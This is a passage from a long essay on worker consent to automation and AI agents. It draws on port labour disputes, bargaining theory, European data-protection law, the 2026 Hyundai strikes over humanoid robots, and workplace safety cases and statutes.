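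In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal policy for Congress, reported that the ten largest American container ports all used some form of automation. The people it interviewed gave mixed accounts of how automation affected jobs, safety and speed. Much of this technology is modest, such as scanners that read container numbers at the gate, and its effects are hard to generalise to a driverless yard.

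DP World and the Maritime Union had the same argument in Australia when the Productivity Commission examined the country's port system for *Lifting productivity at Australia's container ports*. They disagreed over how productive the automated cranes at Australian terminals were. DP World Australia's *Supplementary submission to the Productivity Commission responding to submission by MUA* (2022) described several of the union's statements as incomplete or inaccurate.

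Two American studies from 2022 reached opposite conclusions about how automated terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach affected jobs. Michael Nacht and Larry Henry, whose work the port employers funded, found that dockworkers' paid hours had risen 31.5% since 2015 at the two automated terminals and 13.9% at the others. The Economic Roundtable, a research group paid by the ILWU's side, found that automation had removed the equivalent of 572 full-time jobs a year in 2020 and 2021.

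Both sides could be right. Suppose an automated terminal handles 50% more containers and needs 20% less labour per container. Its total hours rise by 20% (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2), so the employers can point to more work. But handling the same number of containers without automation would have raised hours by 50%, and the union counts the difference as lost jobs.

The answer also depends on where the extra containers came from. If automation let the port win trade from other coasts, dockworkers in Los Angeles gained at the expense of dockworkers elsewhere. If the containers came from a neighbouring terminal, hours there fell. There is little about lorry drivers, warehouse staff or customers in either the employers' count or the union's.

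On this evidence, port automation seems to move money from dockworkers to owners more reliably than it speeds up trade. That weakens the claim that dockworkers who refuse it are holding back everyone else. But a union that refuses still has to be willing to shut down the port.

### What a refusal costs everyone else

Estimates of the cost of a port strike vary widely. JPMorgan analysts put the 2024 East Coast strike at up to $4.5 billion a day, while the Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated about $2.1 billion for the first week. Some estimates count the value of all the cargo that stops moving, although most of it arrives later. In 2006, the Congressional Budget Office instead used lost production to estimate that a sudden one-week closure of Los Angeles and Long Beach would cost $65 million to $150 million a day. Longer strikes cost more per day as factories run out of parts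 and shops run out of stock.

Most of the people who bear the cost, whatever the exact figure, have no part in the dispute. A grower with fruit on the quay cannot offer the dockworkers a better deal, and the employers can refuse one without consulting the grower.

American law gives the President a way to act for such people. Under the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a president who believes that a strike or lockout would endanger national health or safety first appoints a board to report on the dispute, but the board may not recommend a settlement. The government can then ask a federal court to stop the strike or lockout. The court can do so only if it finds that the stoppage affects all or a substantial part of an industry and would endanger national health or safety.

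If the court agrees, people return to work while the two sides keep bargaining with help from federal mediators. After 60 days the board reports the employer's last offer. The National Labor Relations Board then has 15 days to hold a secret vote of the workers on that offer and five more to certify the result. The order ends after those 80 days even if the two sides haven't settled, and the workers are then free to strike.

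Richard Nixon used the power to obtain an order during the West Coast dock strike of 1971, and the dockworkers walked out again when it expired. In 2002 George W. Bush used it to end a ten-day West Coast lockout, which was mainly over technology. Employers wanted to use scanners and electronic records for work that union clerks did by hand, and the union wanted any jobs the technology created. The contract that followed let employers bring in the technology and guaranteed work for the existing clerks, which was close to the 1960 formula.

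Joe Biden refused to use the power in October 2024, despite pressure from the US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers. He preferred to let the two sides bargain, and the strike ended after three days. If he had sought an order, the dockworkers would have lost much of their leverage for 80 days, including the Christmas season.

The President's emergency power under Taft-Hartley protects outsiders from a stoppage, but outsiders who object to the contract itself have no equivalent protection. If a union and an employer sign a contract that raises shipping costs or fills a yard with unsafe machines, the President cannot use the Act to make them wait 80 days. In Los Angeles, residents had to rely on a permit for charging stations.

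The same ports nearly stopped again in autumn 2026, this time over about 250 security guards who check identity documents at the terminal gates and patrol the yards. The guards belong to a branch of the ILWU with its own contract, which expired in July 2025. In October their president, Luisa Gratz, wrote to other maritime unions asking for support (Schuler, 2026, *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals*).

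The guards make up about 2% of the union's workforce at the two ports, but they work at six terminals that handle some 85% of Long Beach's cargo and a third of Los Angeles's. Thousands of dockworkers with separate contracts were expected not to cross the guards' picket lines. Donegan (2026), in *Strike vote by security workers threatens to halt most cargo at Port*, put the two ports' trade at more than $1.6 trillion in 2025, or over $4 billion a day.

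Outsiders could do little except appeal to both sides. The Port of Long Beach, which owns the land, told its customers that it was not a party to the negotiations. More than 110 trade associations called for a deal and warned that containers might take weeks or months to clear after a strike (Schuler, 2026, *More Than 110 Trade Groups Urge Deal as LA-Long Beach Port Strike*). Federal mediators joined the talks, and the two sides postponed the deadline three times, from 1 November to 20 November (Curtis, 2026, *LA Port Strike Threat Deferred Again As Labor Talks Drag On*).

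Southern California port employers and the watchmen's union reached a tentative agreement on 21 November, hours after the contract's last extension had run out. gCaptain's *Southern California Port Employers, Watchmen Union Reach Tentative Deal* (2026) reported that the old terms would continue until the guards voted on the agreement. The employers had offered a $3,200 bonus, better pensions and a rise in average full-time earnings from more than $170,000 to $198,000. Neither side published the final terms, according to MyNewsLA's *Security Workers Reach Deal, Averting Strike at LA, Long Beach Ports* (2026).

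Technology does not seem to have been an issue in the dispute. The employers' public offer concerned pay, health care and pensions, and the reports of Gratz's letter do not mention automation. The dispute still helps show how much weight a union's refusal would carry if an employer wanted to automate the gates. The offered rise would cost at most $7 million a year for all 250 guards, far less than the value of the trade they could stop in a single day. Employers would pay a great deal to avoid that, so the guards could probably get good terms in exchange for accepting cameras that read identity cards. A customer's warehouse staff might lose weeks of work if the talks failed, but they would have no vote on those terms.

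## Does consent count when workers cannot afford to refuse?

The port guards could expect good terms because their refusal would have stopped much of the trade at two large ports. Most workers who refuse an AI agent disrupt very little, and some will lose their jobs whether or not they agree. What workers get for agreeing depends largely on each side's fallback, meaning how well the workers and their employer would each do without a deal.

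### How the fallback sets the price

John Nash proposed a rule for which deal two sides will reach in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Each side's gain is how much better the deal is for it than its fallback. Under this rule, the two sides settle on the deal that makes the product of their gains as large as possible. If they can pay each other in money and both value it in the same way, they split the total gain equally.

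Suppose an AI agent would save a firm $100,000 but cost its workers $60,000 in lost overtime and worse shifts. If the workers can block it, neither side gains or loses anything without a deal. Deploying the agent produces a net gain of $40,000, so each side should end up $20,000 ahead. The firm therefore pays the workers $80,000, made up of $60,000 for their loss and $20,000 as their share of the gain.

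Suppose the firm can move the work to another site and still gain $80,000, while the workers lose $60,000 anyway. Without a deal the two sides together gain $20,000, and with one they gain $40,000. The deal adds $20,000, and the firm pays the workers half of that, $10,000. The workers end up $50,000 worse off, but refusing would have cost them $60,000, so they sensibly vote yes.

In both cases the firm can report that its staff agreed to the agent. In the earlier example of the repair engineers, the right to refuse was worth at least $30,000 because the firm could not bypass it. A right to refuse an agent at one site is worth much less to workers whose employer has another site.

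In a third version, the law requires the firm to pay $30,000 in severance if it moves the work. This lowers the firm's fallback to $50,000 and the workers' loss without a deal to $30,000. The same rule as before then gives the workers $40,000 for accepting the agent, even though the firm never moves the work or pays severance.

| In thousands of dollars | Workers can block the agent | Firm can move the work | Firm can move but owes severance |
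|---|---|---|---|
| Firm without a deal | 0 | 80 | 50 |
| Workers without a deal | 0 | −60 | −30 |
| Payment for agreeing | 80 | 10 | 40 |
| Firm after the deal | 20 | 90 | 60 |
| Workers after the deal | 20 | −50 | −20 |

In real bargains, workers with no savings may settle for less than the rule would give them, because they fear a breakdown in negotiations more than the firm does.

### What most workers have to fall back on

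For most American workers, the alternative to consenting is to find another job on their own. According to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026), nearly 90% of the workforce, or about 130 million people, have no union representation. In France, by contrast, industry-wide agreements cover nearly all employees, whether or not they belong to a union.

Finding another job is a good fallback where many employers compete for staff, but often they don't. *Monopsony in the US Labor Market* (Chen Yeh, Claudia Macaluso and Brad Hershbein, 2022) estimated that the average factory worker received about 65 cents of each extra dollar their work brought in. If employers competed perfectly for staff, the figure would be close to a dollar.

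Elena Prager and Matt Schmitt found in *Employer Consolidation and Wages* (2021) that when a hospital merger left far fewer employers in an area, pay rose more slowly for nurses and others whose skills were of little use outside hospitals. The slowdown was smaller where unions were strong. Mergers had no clear effect on the pay of hospital cleaners, who can also clean offices. A nurse who dislikes the AI agent that sets her shifts may have only one other hospital within driving distance, and it may use the same agent.

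Improving workers' fallback does not always raise their pay. *Wages and the Value of Nonemployment* (Jäger, Schoefer and colleagues, 2020) examined four reforms that made Austrian unemployment benefits more generous. Under Nash's rule, employed people's wages should have risen too, since losing a job now meant losing less income. They rose by less than one cent for each extra dollar of benefit. Perhaps few workers think of unemployment as something they could threaten to choose. If so, a better benefit would support a claims handler who lost her job to an agent, but would not help her bargain over the agent's deployment.

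Workers may also misjudge their alternatives. In *Worker Beliefs About Outside Options* (2024), Jäger, Roth and colleagues found that low-paid German workers wrongly assumed that other employers paid about the same as their own. An employee who believes this may accept poor terms even when better jobs are nearby.

AI itself may make it harder to refuse by reducing workers' other job options. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Since late 2022, their employment had fallen 13% relative to that of less exposed workers, while their pay had hardly changed. If employers respond to AI by leaving posts empty, a junior programmer who objects to an agent has fewer other jobs to move to.

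Other findings are less gloomy. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, matched surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found practically no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at the AI company Anthropic, reported in 2026 that unemployment had not generally risen in occupations exposed to AI, though they saw signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people. Most of this evidence concerns chatbots, so it may understate the effects of agents. The evidence suggests that the options workers have if they refuse have worsened most for people at the start of their careers, who are also the least likely to have a say in the terms of deployment.

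### Why European law doubts an employee's yes

European data protection law starts from what would happen to an individual who refused. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent counts only if a person gives it freely and can withdraw it as easily as they gave it. The European Data Protection Board concludes that employers should not rely on consent for most processing of staff data, because staff may be afraid to refuse, for example when asked to agree to camera monitoring.

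The regulation itself does not forbid employers from relying on consent. The European Commission's first draft, in 2012, gave employment as an example of a relationship too unequal for valid consent, but the final text dropped the example. Under German law, courts must consider the employee's dependence, but consent may be free if it brings the employee a legal or economic advantage, or if employer and employee want the same thing. If an employee agrees to let an agent read her calendar so that it can book her holidays, her consent would probably count as free.

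In 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined a branch of the accounting firm PwC €150,000, partly because it had asked employees to consent to processing that it meant to carry out on other legal grounds. Staff had signed believing that their answer mattered. An employer that intends to run an AI agent over staff emails whether or not staff agree does better to tell them so and justify it than to ask for their consent.

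Bargaining through representatives reduces the fear of reprisal that concerns the Board, since a manager cannot easily punish one person for the result of a secret ballot of 300. But representatives cannot sign away the GDPR's protection. In December 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the cloud staff-records system Workday, that works agreements must meet the GDPR's standards and that courts may review whether the processing they allow is necessary.

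The GDPR covers personal data, but an agent that takes over a whole department's invoices may need hardly any data about the people it replaces, so the law gives them little help. A secret ballot does not help them much either if they fear that the firm will move the work elsewhere.

### Hyundai Motor and the Atlas robots

Workers at Hyundai Motor in South Korea are far better placed to refuse than most. Their union has about 40,000 members and can halt production at the country's largest carmaker. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes a humanoid robot called Atlas. At a trade fair in January 2026, Hyundai announced that Atlas would start work at its American plant in Georgia by 2028 and later at other factories.

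The union replied on 22 January that "not a single robot" could enter a worksite without a union-management agreement, as The Korea Times (2026) reported. It pointed out that a robot costs an estimated 14 million won (about $9,500) a year to maintain, far less than a worker's pay. Hyundai said the robots would mainly do repetitive and dangerous jobs that people avoid. An official of the UN's International Labour Organization called the union's stance a "typical bargaining tactic", according to People Matters' *Hyundai’s humanoids plan sparks union protests*.

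He may have been right, but the union later made specific demands. In the annual pay talks, which opened in May, it demanded guaranteed employment and working conditions in relation to AI, along with a bonus worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. More than 86% of members voted for a strike in June (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*).

In early July, Hyundai and its union came close to a special pact requiring the company to consult the union on matters including AI, batteries and how its electric-car plants are run, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). They were also discussing a move from hourly pay to monthly salaries. Financial News' *Robots Are Taking Our Overtime Pay* (2026) linked the pay change to coming changes in production. Workers who depend on overtime could lose income to robots long before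 they lose their jobs.

Hyundai Motor workers began striking in mid-July. *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (Yoo, 2026) described the strikes as the car industry's first over humanoid robots and quoted the union as insisting on workers' "prior consent". A Hyundai official said the company had not decided anything and was still discussing the matter with the union. On 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

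By then its members had struck for 60 hours. Because the plants run two shifts, that stopped the lines for 120 hours. The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* cited industry estimates of about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won (roughly $1.7 billion) in sales lost. *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026), in the same newspaper, put the lost sales at more than 1 trillion won.

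The deal came on 25 August. Monthly base pay rose by 100,000 won (about $72), and each worker received 15 shares and a performance bonus of 400% of monthly base pay plus 12.7 million won. Hyundai agreed to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028 and to drop ten legal claims against the union for damages. On robots, it agreed to share information about new projects and to work with the union on responding to changes in the industry. Both sides also said that robots and AI were essential to the company's survival.

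None of the published accounts mentions a right for the union to refuse a robot or reports that the union withdrew its January demand, so the two sides seem to have left the question open. The reported terms on technology look no stronger than the consultation pact they had nearly agreed in July, before the strikes.

Members voted on the package on 31 August. According to Money Today's *Performance bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won* (2026), 31,166 of the 39,638 members took part and 19,183 voted in favour, which is 61.55% of those voting and about 48% of the whole membership. Over 11,900 voted against. Members had to accept or reject the whole package, so someone who wanted both the bonus and a veto over robots could not say so on the ballot.

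It is unclear how much the robots mattered. Money Today listed the main disputes as bonuses, the reinstatement of dismissed workers and the retirement age. *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협* (권 and 황, 2026) reported one view of the deal as a trade, in which the union gave way on the pace of the factories' transformation and gained job security. If so, the security was modest, since 500 hires equal little more than 1% of the membership. The vote shows that most voters preferred this package to more strikes, but Hyundai would be overstating the result if it cited the vote as consent to Atlas.

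The bargaining example helps to explain the result. In August Hyundai badly needed its Korean plants to build three important new models, so the union had strong bargaining power over anything the company could pay at once. It had less power over robots that would first go to Georgia in 2028, where its members do not work and cannot strike. In January the union had complained that Hyundai planned to raise the Georgia plant's capacity from under 100,000 cars a year to more than 500,000, which it saw as a plan to move production out of Korea. Members therefore did not need a threat from Hyundai to know that it could move their work.

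Refusal had also been personally risky, because a union and its activists can face damages claims for years. A Korean law in force since March 2026, which the press calls the Yellow Envelope Act, limits such claims. It also widens the definition of an employer, so a large firm may have to bargain with its subcontractors' staff. Hyundai refused demands made on behalf of those workers in the pay talks because they were not a party, according to Herald Business' *Hyundai Motor's 8th wage talks*. At the time, a labour commission had yet to rule on whether the new law applied. The subcontracted workers may work on the same lines as the robots, with a worse fallback than union members and no vote on the deal.

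Hyundai's sister company Kia reached a similar pay deal on the same day without a strike (홍, 2026, *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*). Its union obtained a promise that both sides would try to make greater competitiveness lead to secure jobs. Kia's workers probably benefited from the pressure at Hyundai, but Kia's deal suggests that Hyundai's 60 hours of strikes won little extra protection against robots.

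### What union contracts contain

Many American union members do not know whether their contracts cover systems that monitor or manage them. Hertel-Fernandez surveyed 1,634 union members with the polling firm YouGov in January and February 2025 for *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026). He asked whether their contracts required employers to do any of six things: notify workers about new monitoring tools, explain how the data would be used, limit what was collected, or let workers see, correct or dispute their data.

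Only 38% reported at least one such clause, and 42% did not know. Depending on how many of the unsure respondents had one, the true share could be anywhere from 38% to 80%. Notice clauses were the most common, at 23%, and clauses giving workers access to their data were the least common. The survey included no question about a right to refuse a system.

Members whose unions had prepared to strike were about 7 percentage points more likely to report a clause, and so were those whose unions had invited them to bargaining sessions. These gaps remained after Hertel-Fernandez controlled for sector, union and personal background. That fits the idea that workers win better terms when they can credibly refuse. But an active union may also be better at telling members what it has won, and a survey of what people know about their contracts can't distinguish between these explanations.

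Of members whose contract dated from 2021 or earlier, 51% reported a clause, against 36% of those with a contract from 2024 or 2025. This is odd because AI had received much more attention by then, and Hertel-Fernandez has no firm explanation. Perhaps some of the older clauses covered cameras and keystroke loggers, and members counted them.

Members who reported a clause were more likely to feel they understood the tools and had a say in how their employer used technology. Even so, 34% of all members said they had no meaningful input. Many of them understood the tools well, but being told about a system does not make it possible to refuse it.

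Some union contracts contain enforceable clauses on AI. The NewsGuild, a union of American journalists, has between 85 and 90 contracts that mention AI, its president told Axios. Politico's reporters used theirs to take management to arbitration over AI tools in the newsroom, and the arbitrator ruled in late 2025 that the company had broken the contract. Because the journalists could enforce their agreement without risking their jobs, they had a much better alternative to accepting the tools than a reporter acting alone would have had.

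### What workers would choose

Some workers who cannot afford to refuse an agent would have welcomed it anyway, so having poor alternatives does not prove that they agreed against their will. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) studied which tasks workers want agents to take over. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks that people do on computers.

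Workers rated how much they would want an AI system to completely do each of several tasks from their own job, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). Before answering, they talked about their work in a recorded interview and considered whether they enjoyed a task and feared losing their job. The average rating was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. The most common reason for wanting automation, given in about 69% of favourable answers, was to free time for more valuable work.

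The enthusiasm was mostly mild. Only about 7% of tasks scored 4 or more, and about 6% scored 2 or less. In the interviews, 28% of workers voiced fears or other negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% distrusted its accuracy or reliability, and 23% feared it would replace them.

Shao and colleagues also asked 52 AI specialists which of the tasks agents could already do. They compared these ratings with the workers' and found that about 41% of the matches between tasks and start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator were for tasks that workers did not much want automated. Developers build what employers will buy, so workers' wishes are unlikely to come first. But for an employer that wants genuine consent, the tasks workers would gladly hand over are an obvious place to start.

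The question of whether workers want an AI system to do a task doesn't specify who keeps the time saved. An accountant may want an agent to reconcile her accounts because she imagines spending Friday afternoon with clients, but she might answer differently if her manager would instead cut her hours by a fifth. The participants were also recruited through online work platforms and LinkedIn, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than average. They rated tasks in advance, whereas some of the difficulty in the interviews by Lee and colleagues appeared only after deployment, when staff had to explain decisions that a system had already made.

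The study is still useful because nobody's job depended on the answers. If a confidential survey shows that staff want the agent, a later agreement probably reflects their views even when they had little power to refuse. If the survey shows that they don't want it and they sign anyway, they agreed because of what the employer offered, which may have been little.

### When an unequal bargain is still consent

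Defenders of such deals reply that workers can consent to an unequal bargain. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that a choice between bad options is voluntary as long as the people who narrowed the options acted within their rights. On this view, a worker who accepts $10,000 because the firm could lawfully move the work has consented as fully as one who receives $80,000.

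Refusing to recognise the consent of people with few options can also reduce those options further. If a court declared the $10,000 deal void and changed nothing else, the firm would move the work and the workers would lose the full $60,000.

The philosopher Serena Olsaretti disagrees with Nozick in *Liberty, Desert and the Market* (2004). She holds that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, whoever is to blame. This fits many people's intuition about a single parent who accepts constant monitoring to keep the only job in town. But a patient who will die without an operation has no acceptable alternative either, and doctors rightly treat her consent as valid, so a lack of acceptable alternatives cannot by itself invalidate consent.

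A patient who needs surgery to survive can still validly consent to it, because the surgeon did not cause the illness and would do nothing wrong by leaving if she refused. An employer who wins agreement by threatening to do something it has no right to do does not have valid consent. American law makes a similar distinction for unions. In *Gissel Packing* (1969) the Supreme Court allowed employers to predict, on the basis of objective facts, that a plant may have to close if staff join a union, but not to threaten closure as a punishment. In 2011 the National Labor Relations Board's chief prosecutor accused Boeing of placing an aircraft assembly line in South Carolina to retaliate for strikes in Washington State. The case ended when the company and the union agreed a contract, before any court decided whether the accusation was true. Moving work because another site is cheaper weakens workers'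 bargaining position, but their consent is invalid only if they give in to a firm that moves work to punish them.

Consent also fails if the employer lies about its fallback. Workers who accept $10,000 because the firm falsely says it can move have given up $70,000 on the basis of a lie. The law offers little protection against such bluffs. Since *Truitt* (1956), an American employer that claims it cannot afford a union's demand must be ready to show its accounts, but an employer that merely says it is unwilling to pay does not have to.

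An employee who must click "I agree" to a monitoring agent before she can use her laptop has not authorised it because, as with consultation, her refusal would not have stopped the deployment.

Workers' consent is valid, even to bad terms, if the employer would act within its rights, tells the truth about its options and would really do something different if they refused. Bad terms call for a remedy other than treating the consent as invalid. In *Uber v. Heller* (2020), a food-delivery driver's contract required him to pay about US$14,500 in fees before he could take a dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands. The Supreme Court of Canada struck out the arbitration clause because the parties had unequal bargaining power and the bargain was grossly unfair. The court had to find both, but the driver did not have to show that he had never agreed to work for Uber.

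Courts can do this for an extreme clause, but they are badly placed to decide whether workers should have received $10,000 or $40,000 for accepting an agent. Legislatures can instead change the fallback, for example with the severance rule in the table, but they cannot raise it without limit. With a fallback of $80,000, the firm would gain nothing by moving, and the workers could ask for $90,000 of the $100,000 the agent saves. A firm that expected to pay that much might not open a site there, so the people it would have hired would never vote on an agent.

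## Can workers consent to unsafe work?

When a strong union negotiates over an AI agent, it can make concessions on hours, rosters and even jobs, but it cannot lawfully agree to remove the guard from a machine. In Britain, Australia and the United States, an employer that breaks safety law cannot defend itself by showing that its staff agreed to the danger, even if they agreed freely and were well paid for it. Judges once took the opposite view.

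### When taking the job meant taking the risk

Charles Priestley worked for a butcher, Thomas Fowler, who sent him out on an overloaded van. The van gave way and broke Priestley's thigh. A jury awarded him £100, but an English court overturned the award in *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Lord Abinger reasoned that a servant may refuse work he thinks dangerous, and that Priestley probably knew as much about the van's condition as Fowler did.

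The chief justice of Massachusetts, Lemuel Shaw, added an economic argument in *Farwell v Boston and Worcester Rail Road* (1842). Nicholas Farwell, an engine driver, had lost his right hand when a colleague left a switch in the wrong position and derailed his train. He earned $2 a day, more than he had earned as a machinist, and Shaw presumed that the wage included payment for the ordinary dangers of the job, including a colleague's carelessness. Economists would later look for such a wage premium in pay records, but Shaw assumed it, so it did not matter whether Farwell had bargained over the risk.

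Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, a person who knowingly accepts a danger cannot claim for the harm it causes. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, narrowed this doctrine in *Smith v Baker* (1891). Smith drilled rock in a railway cutting while a crane swung stones over his head without warning. He knew this was dangerous but kept working, and a stone fell on him. The majority held that staying in a job despite a known danger does not by itself mean a worker has agreed to bear the risk of his employer's negligence. Lord Bramwell dissented, arguing that Smith's wages were his full payment for the work and its risks.

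These cases were all about who should pay after an accident. From the end of the nineteenth century, compensation schemes paid injured workers regardless of fault, which made the doctrine much less important. Modern safety statutes went further and imposed duties on employers before anyone was hurt.

### The general duty clause and SeaWorld

The US Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 set up an agency, OSHA, which writes detailed standards for particular dangers. Where no standard exists, OSHA can rely on the Act's general duty clause, which requires employers to keep work "free from recognized hazards" that are likely to kill or seriously injure their employees. In the D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014), a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington, the judges listed what the government has to prove:

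1. An activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee.
2. The employer or its industry recognised the hazard.
3. The hazard was likely to cause death or serious physical harm, or did cause it.
4. A feasible measure existed that would have removed the hazard or materially reduced it.

Dawn Brancheau, a trainer at SeaWorld Orlando, was lying on a platform just under the water during a show in February 2010. A killer whale called Tilikum was supposed to copy her by rolling over, but instead it dragged her into the pool, and she drowned. Tilikum had killed a trainer in Canada in 1991.

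SeaWorld did not dispute the first and third elements. It denied that the hazard was recognised, because it thought its training programme controlled the risk. The court pointed to SeaWorld's own special rules for Tilikum, and to reports of whales biting trainers and pulling them under. SeaWorld had already put a barrier or a minimum distance between Tilikum and its trainers after the death, so it was feasible to do the same with the other whales. OSHA had proposed a penalty of $70,000, but the final fine was $7,000.

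SeaWorld also argued that its trainers had "formally accepted and controlled their own exposure" to the danger. The court answered that Congress had placed the duty on the employer, and that assumption of risk does not limit that duty. None of the four elements concerns what the workers agreed to.

The safety programme that failed at SeaWorld resembles the way many firms supervise AI agents. SeaWorld rewarded whales with food for the behaviour it wanted and taught trainers to spot signs of aggression, but sometimes the whales gave none. The administrative judge who first heard the case thought SeaWorld was leaving its trainers to prevent unpredictable behaviour, when that was the company's duty. Developers also train AI agents partly by rewarding them, and employers often count on staff to notice when an agent goes wrong. If an agent controlled a robot arm, a worker's promise to watch it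 carefully would not excuse the employer from fencing off the arm.

### Kavanaugh's dissent

Judge Brett Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, dissented. He asked when society should "paternalistically decide" that people must be protected from risks they are eager to take, and who should make that decision. He had in mind footballers, bull riders and stunt performers, for whom courage despite the risk of injury is part of the achievement. He did not believe Congress had silently given OSHA the power to remake sport and entertainment.

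The majority thought Congress had already answered the question by passing the Act. Loggers and roofers also know the dangers of their work and choose to do it, and the Act covers them. SeaWorld had conceded that its shows did not depend on the public believing that trainers were in danger.

In 2025 OSHA itself sided with Kavanaugh. Its *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* proposed not to use the clause against dangers that are integral to a "professional or performance-based occupation" and that the employer cannot remove without fundamentally changing the activity. The agency estimated that this would affect about 1,500 employees, mostly performers and athletes, but its list of affected sectors was only illustrative, and it invited suggestions for others. The Regulatory Review's *Proposed OSHA Rule Is Dangerous for Workers and the Law* warned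 that industries were already asking for a wider exemption, and argued that assumption of risk underlies both the proposal and the dissent.

Kavanaugh's argument relies on performers wanting to take part, but the proposed test applies whether or not they do. A frightened stuntman who needs the money would lose the clause's protection along with one who loves the work. The proposal would not apply to most people who work beside AI agents, because a warehouse picker's job, for example, does not depend on standing near a dangerous robot.

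### Johnson Controls and the women it barred

Employers can also use safety as a reason to overrule workers. Some jobs at Johnson Controls, a battery maker, exposed people to lead, which can harm a fetus. At first the company warned women of the risk and asked those who wanted the jobs to sign a statement that they had been told. In 1982 it barred all women from these jobs unless they had medical proof that they could not have children. One woman had herself sterilised to keep her job. The company also refused leave to a man who wanted to lower the lead in his blood before becoming a father.

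The Supreme Court ruled in *Johnson Controls* (1991) that the company's ban on fertile women in jobs with lead exposure was unlawful sex discrimination. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that decisions about the welfare of future children belong to parents, not employers. Workers had needed that ruling because safety law had not protected them from a similar policy. American Cyanamid had kept women of childbearing age out of jobs with high lead exposure unless they were surgically sterilised. In 1984 the appeals court in Washington held that the general duty clause did not apply, reasoning that it covers physical conditions at work and not a policy like this one.

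In both *SeaWorld* and *Johnson Controls*, the employer lost because it had passed a safety problem to its staff, although the court overrode the workers' choice in the first case and defended it in the second. SeaWorld left its trainers to manage the whales, and Johnson Controls kept women out of the jobs instead of doing more about the lead. Likewise, if an AI agent sets a pace that injures older pickers, the employer cannot normally solve the problem by hiring only young ones.

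Battery workers who chose to work with lead were also taking a risk on behalf of any children they might have. Justice Byron White, who agreed that the ban was unlawful but would have left employers more room to justify one, pointed out that a warning might protect the company from a mother's claim for damages but not from her child's, because parents generally cannot waive their children's claims.

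### Whom the duty protects

The general duty clause covers only an employer's own employees. Independent contractors are outside OSHA's jurisdiction, and so are customers and neighbours.

British law is broader. Section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their business so that, as far as is reasonably practicable, they do not expose people they do not employ to health or safety risks. In the leading case, Associated Octel had shut a chemical plant for annual maintenance. A specialist contractor's employee was repairing the lining of a tank and had with him an open bucket of acetone, a highly flammable solvent. His lamp broke, the vapour caught fire, and he was badly burned. Octel said the repair was the contractor's business. In 1996 the House of Lords upheld Octel's conviction because maintaining its plant was part of running its own business, whoever did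 the work. By the same reasoning, a firm would find it hard to blame the supplier if a rented AI agent hurt somebody while doing the firm's work.

In the Australian state of New South Wales, the *Work Health and Safety Act 2011* contains both duties. It protects workers, defined to include contractors, agency staff, students on work experience and volunteers. A separate subsection requires businesses to ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their work does not put the health and safety of "other persons" at risk. According to Stevens Vuaran Lawyers' *Health (and safety) is other people*, a court in a prosecution involving a horse trailer read those words to cover anyone likely to be affected by the work, wherever they are.

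### The Digital Work Systems Act

In February 2026 New South Wales became the first Australian state to write AI into its safety law, when its Digital Work Systems Act amended the 2011 statute. The Act defines a digital work system as "an algorithm, artificial intelligence, automation or online platform". According to Mallesons' *New AI related changes to NSW Work Health and Safety laws*, legislators removed "software" from an earlier draft to address fears that the Act would cover email. But "an algorithm" could still cover a spreadsheet formula that sorts a rota.

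The Act adds two duties, whose wording appears in the NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026). Businesses must ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, that their use of digital work systems does not put workers' health and safety at risk. They must do the same for any system that allocates work, and consider whether the allocation creates any of four risks:

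- excessive or unreasonable workloads;
- excessive or unreasonable metrics for tracking performance;
- excessive or unreasonable monitoring or surveillance;
- unlawful discrimination in the conduct of the business.

Mallesons reports that many commentators think the older duty already covered all this, and the government introduced the Act to put the matter beyond doubt. The Act makes a more definite change by giving unions a new inspection power. Union officials with a safety permit could already enter a workplace and inspect systems if they suspected a breach. Now they can also require the business to help them access and examine the system, with between 48 hours' and 14 days' notice. A company that refuses faces a fine of up to A$66,770.

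This power drew most of the opposition. Greenwood (2026), writing for the employers' group Business NSW in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, gives the example of builders who run everything through one portal. An official checking how the portal allocates work might also see the builder's margin on wages or learn that an expensive concrete pour was due the next morning. The worry is reasonable, but access rules could address much of it, for instance by having the business's own staff operate the portal while the official watches. Mark Morey of Unions NSW replied that businesses using these tools responsibly had nothing to fear (OHS Reps, *NSW PASSES DIGITAL WORK SYSTEMS ACT 2026*).

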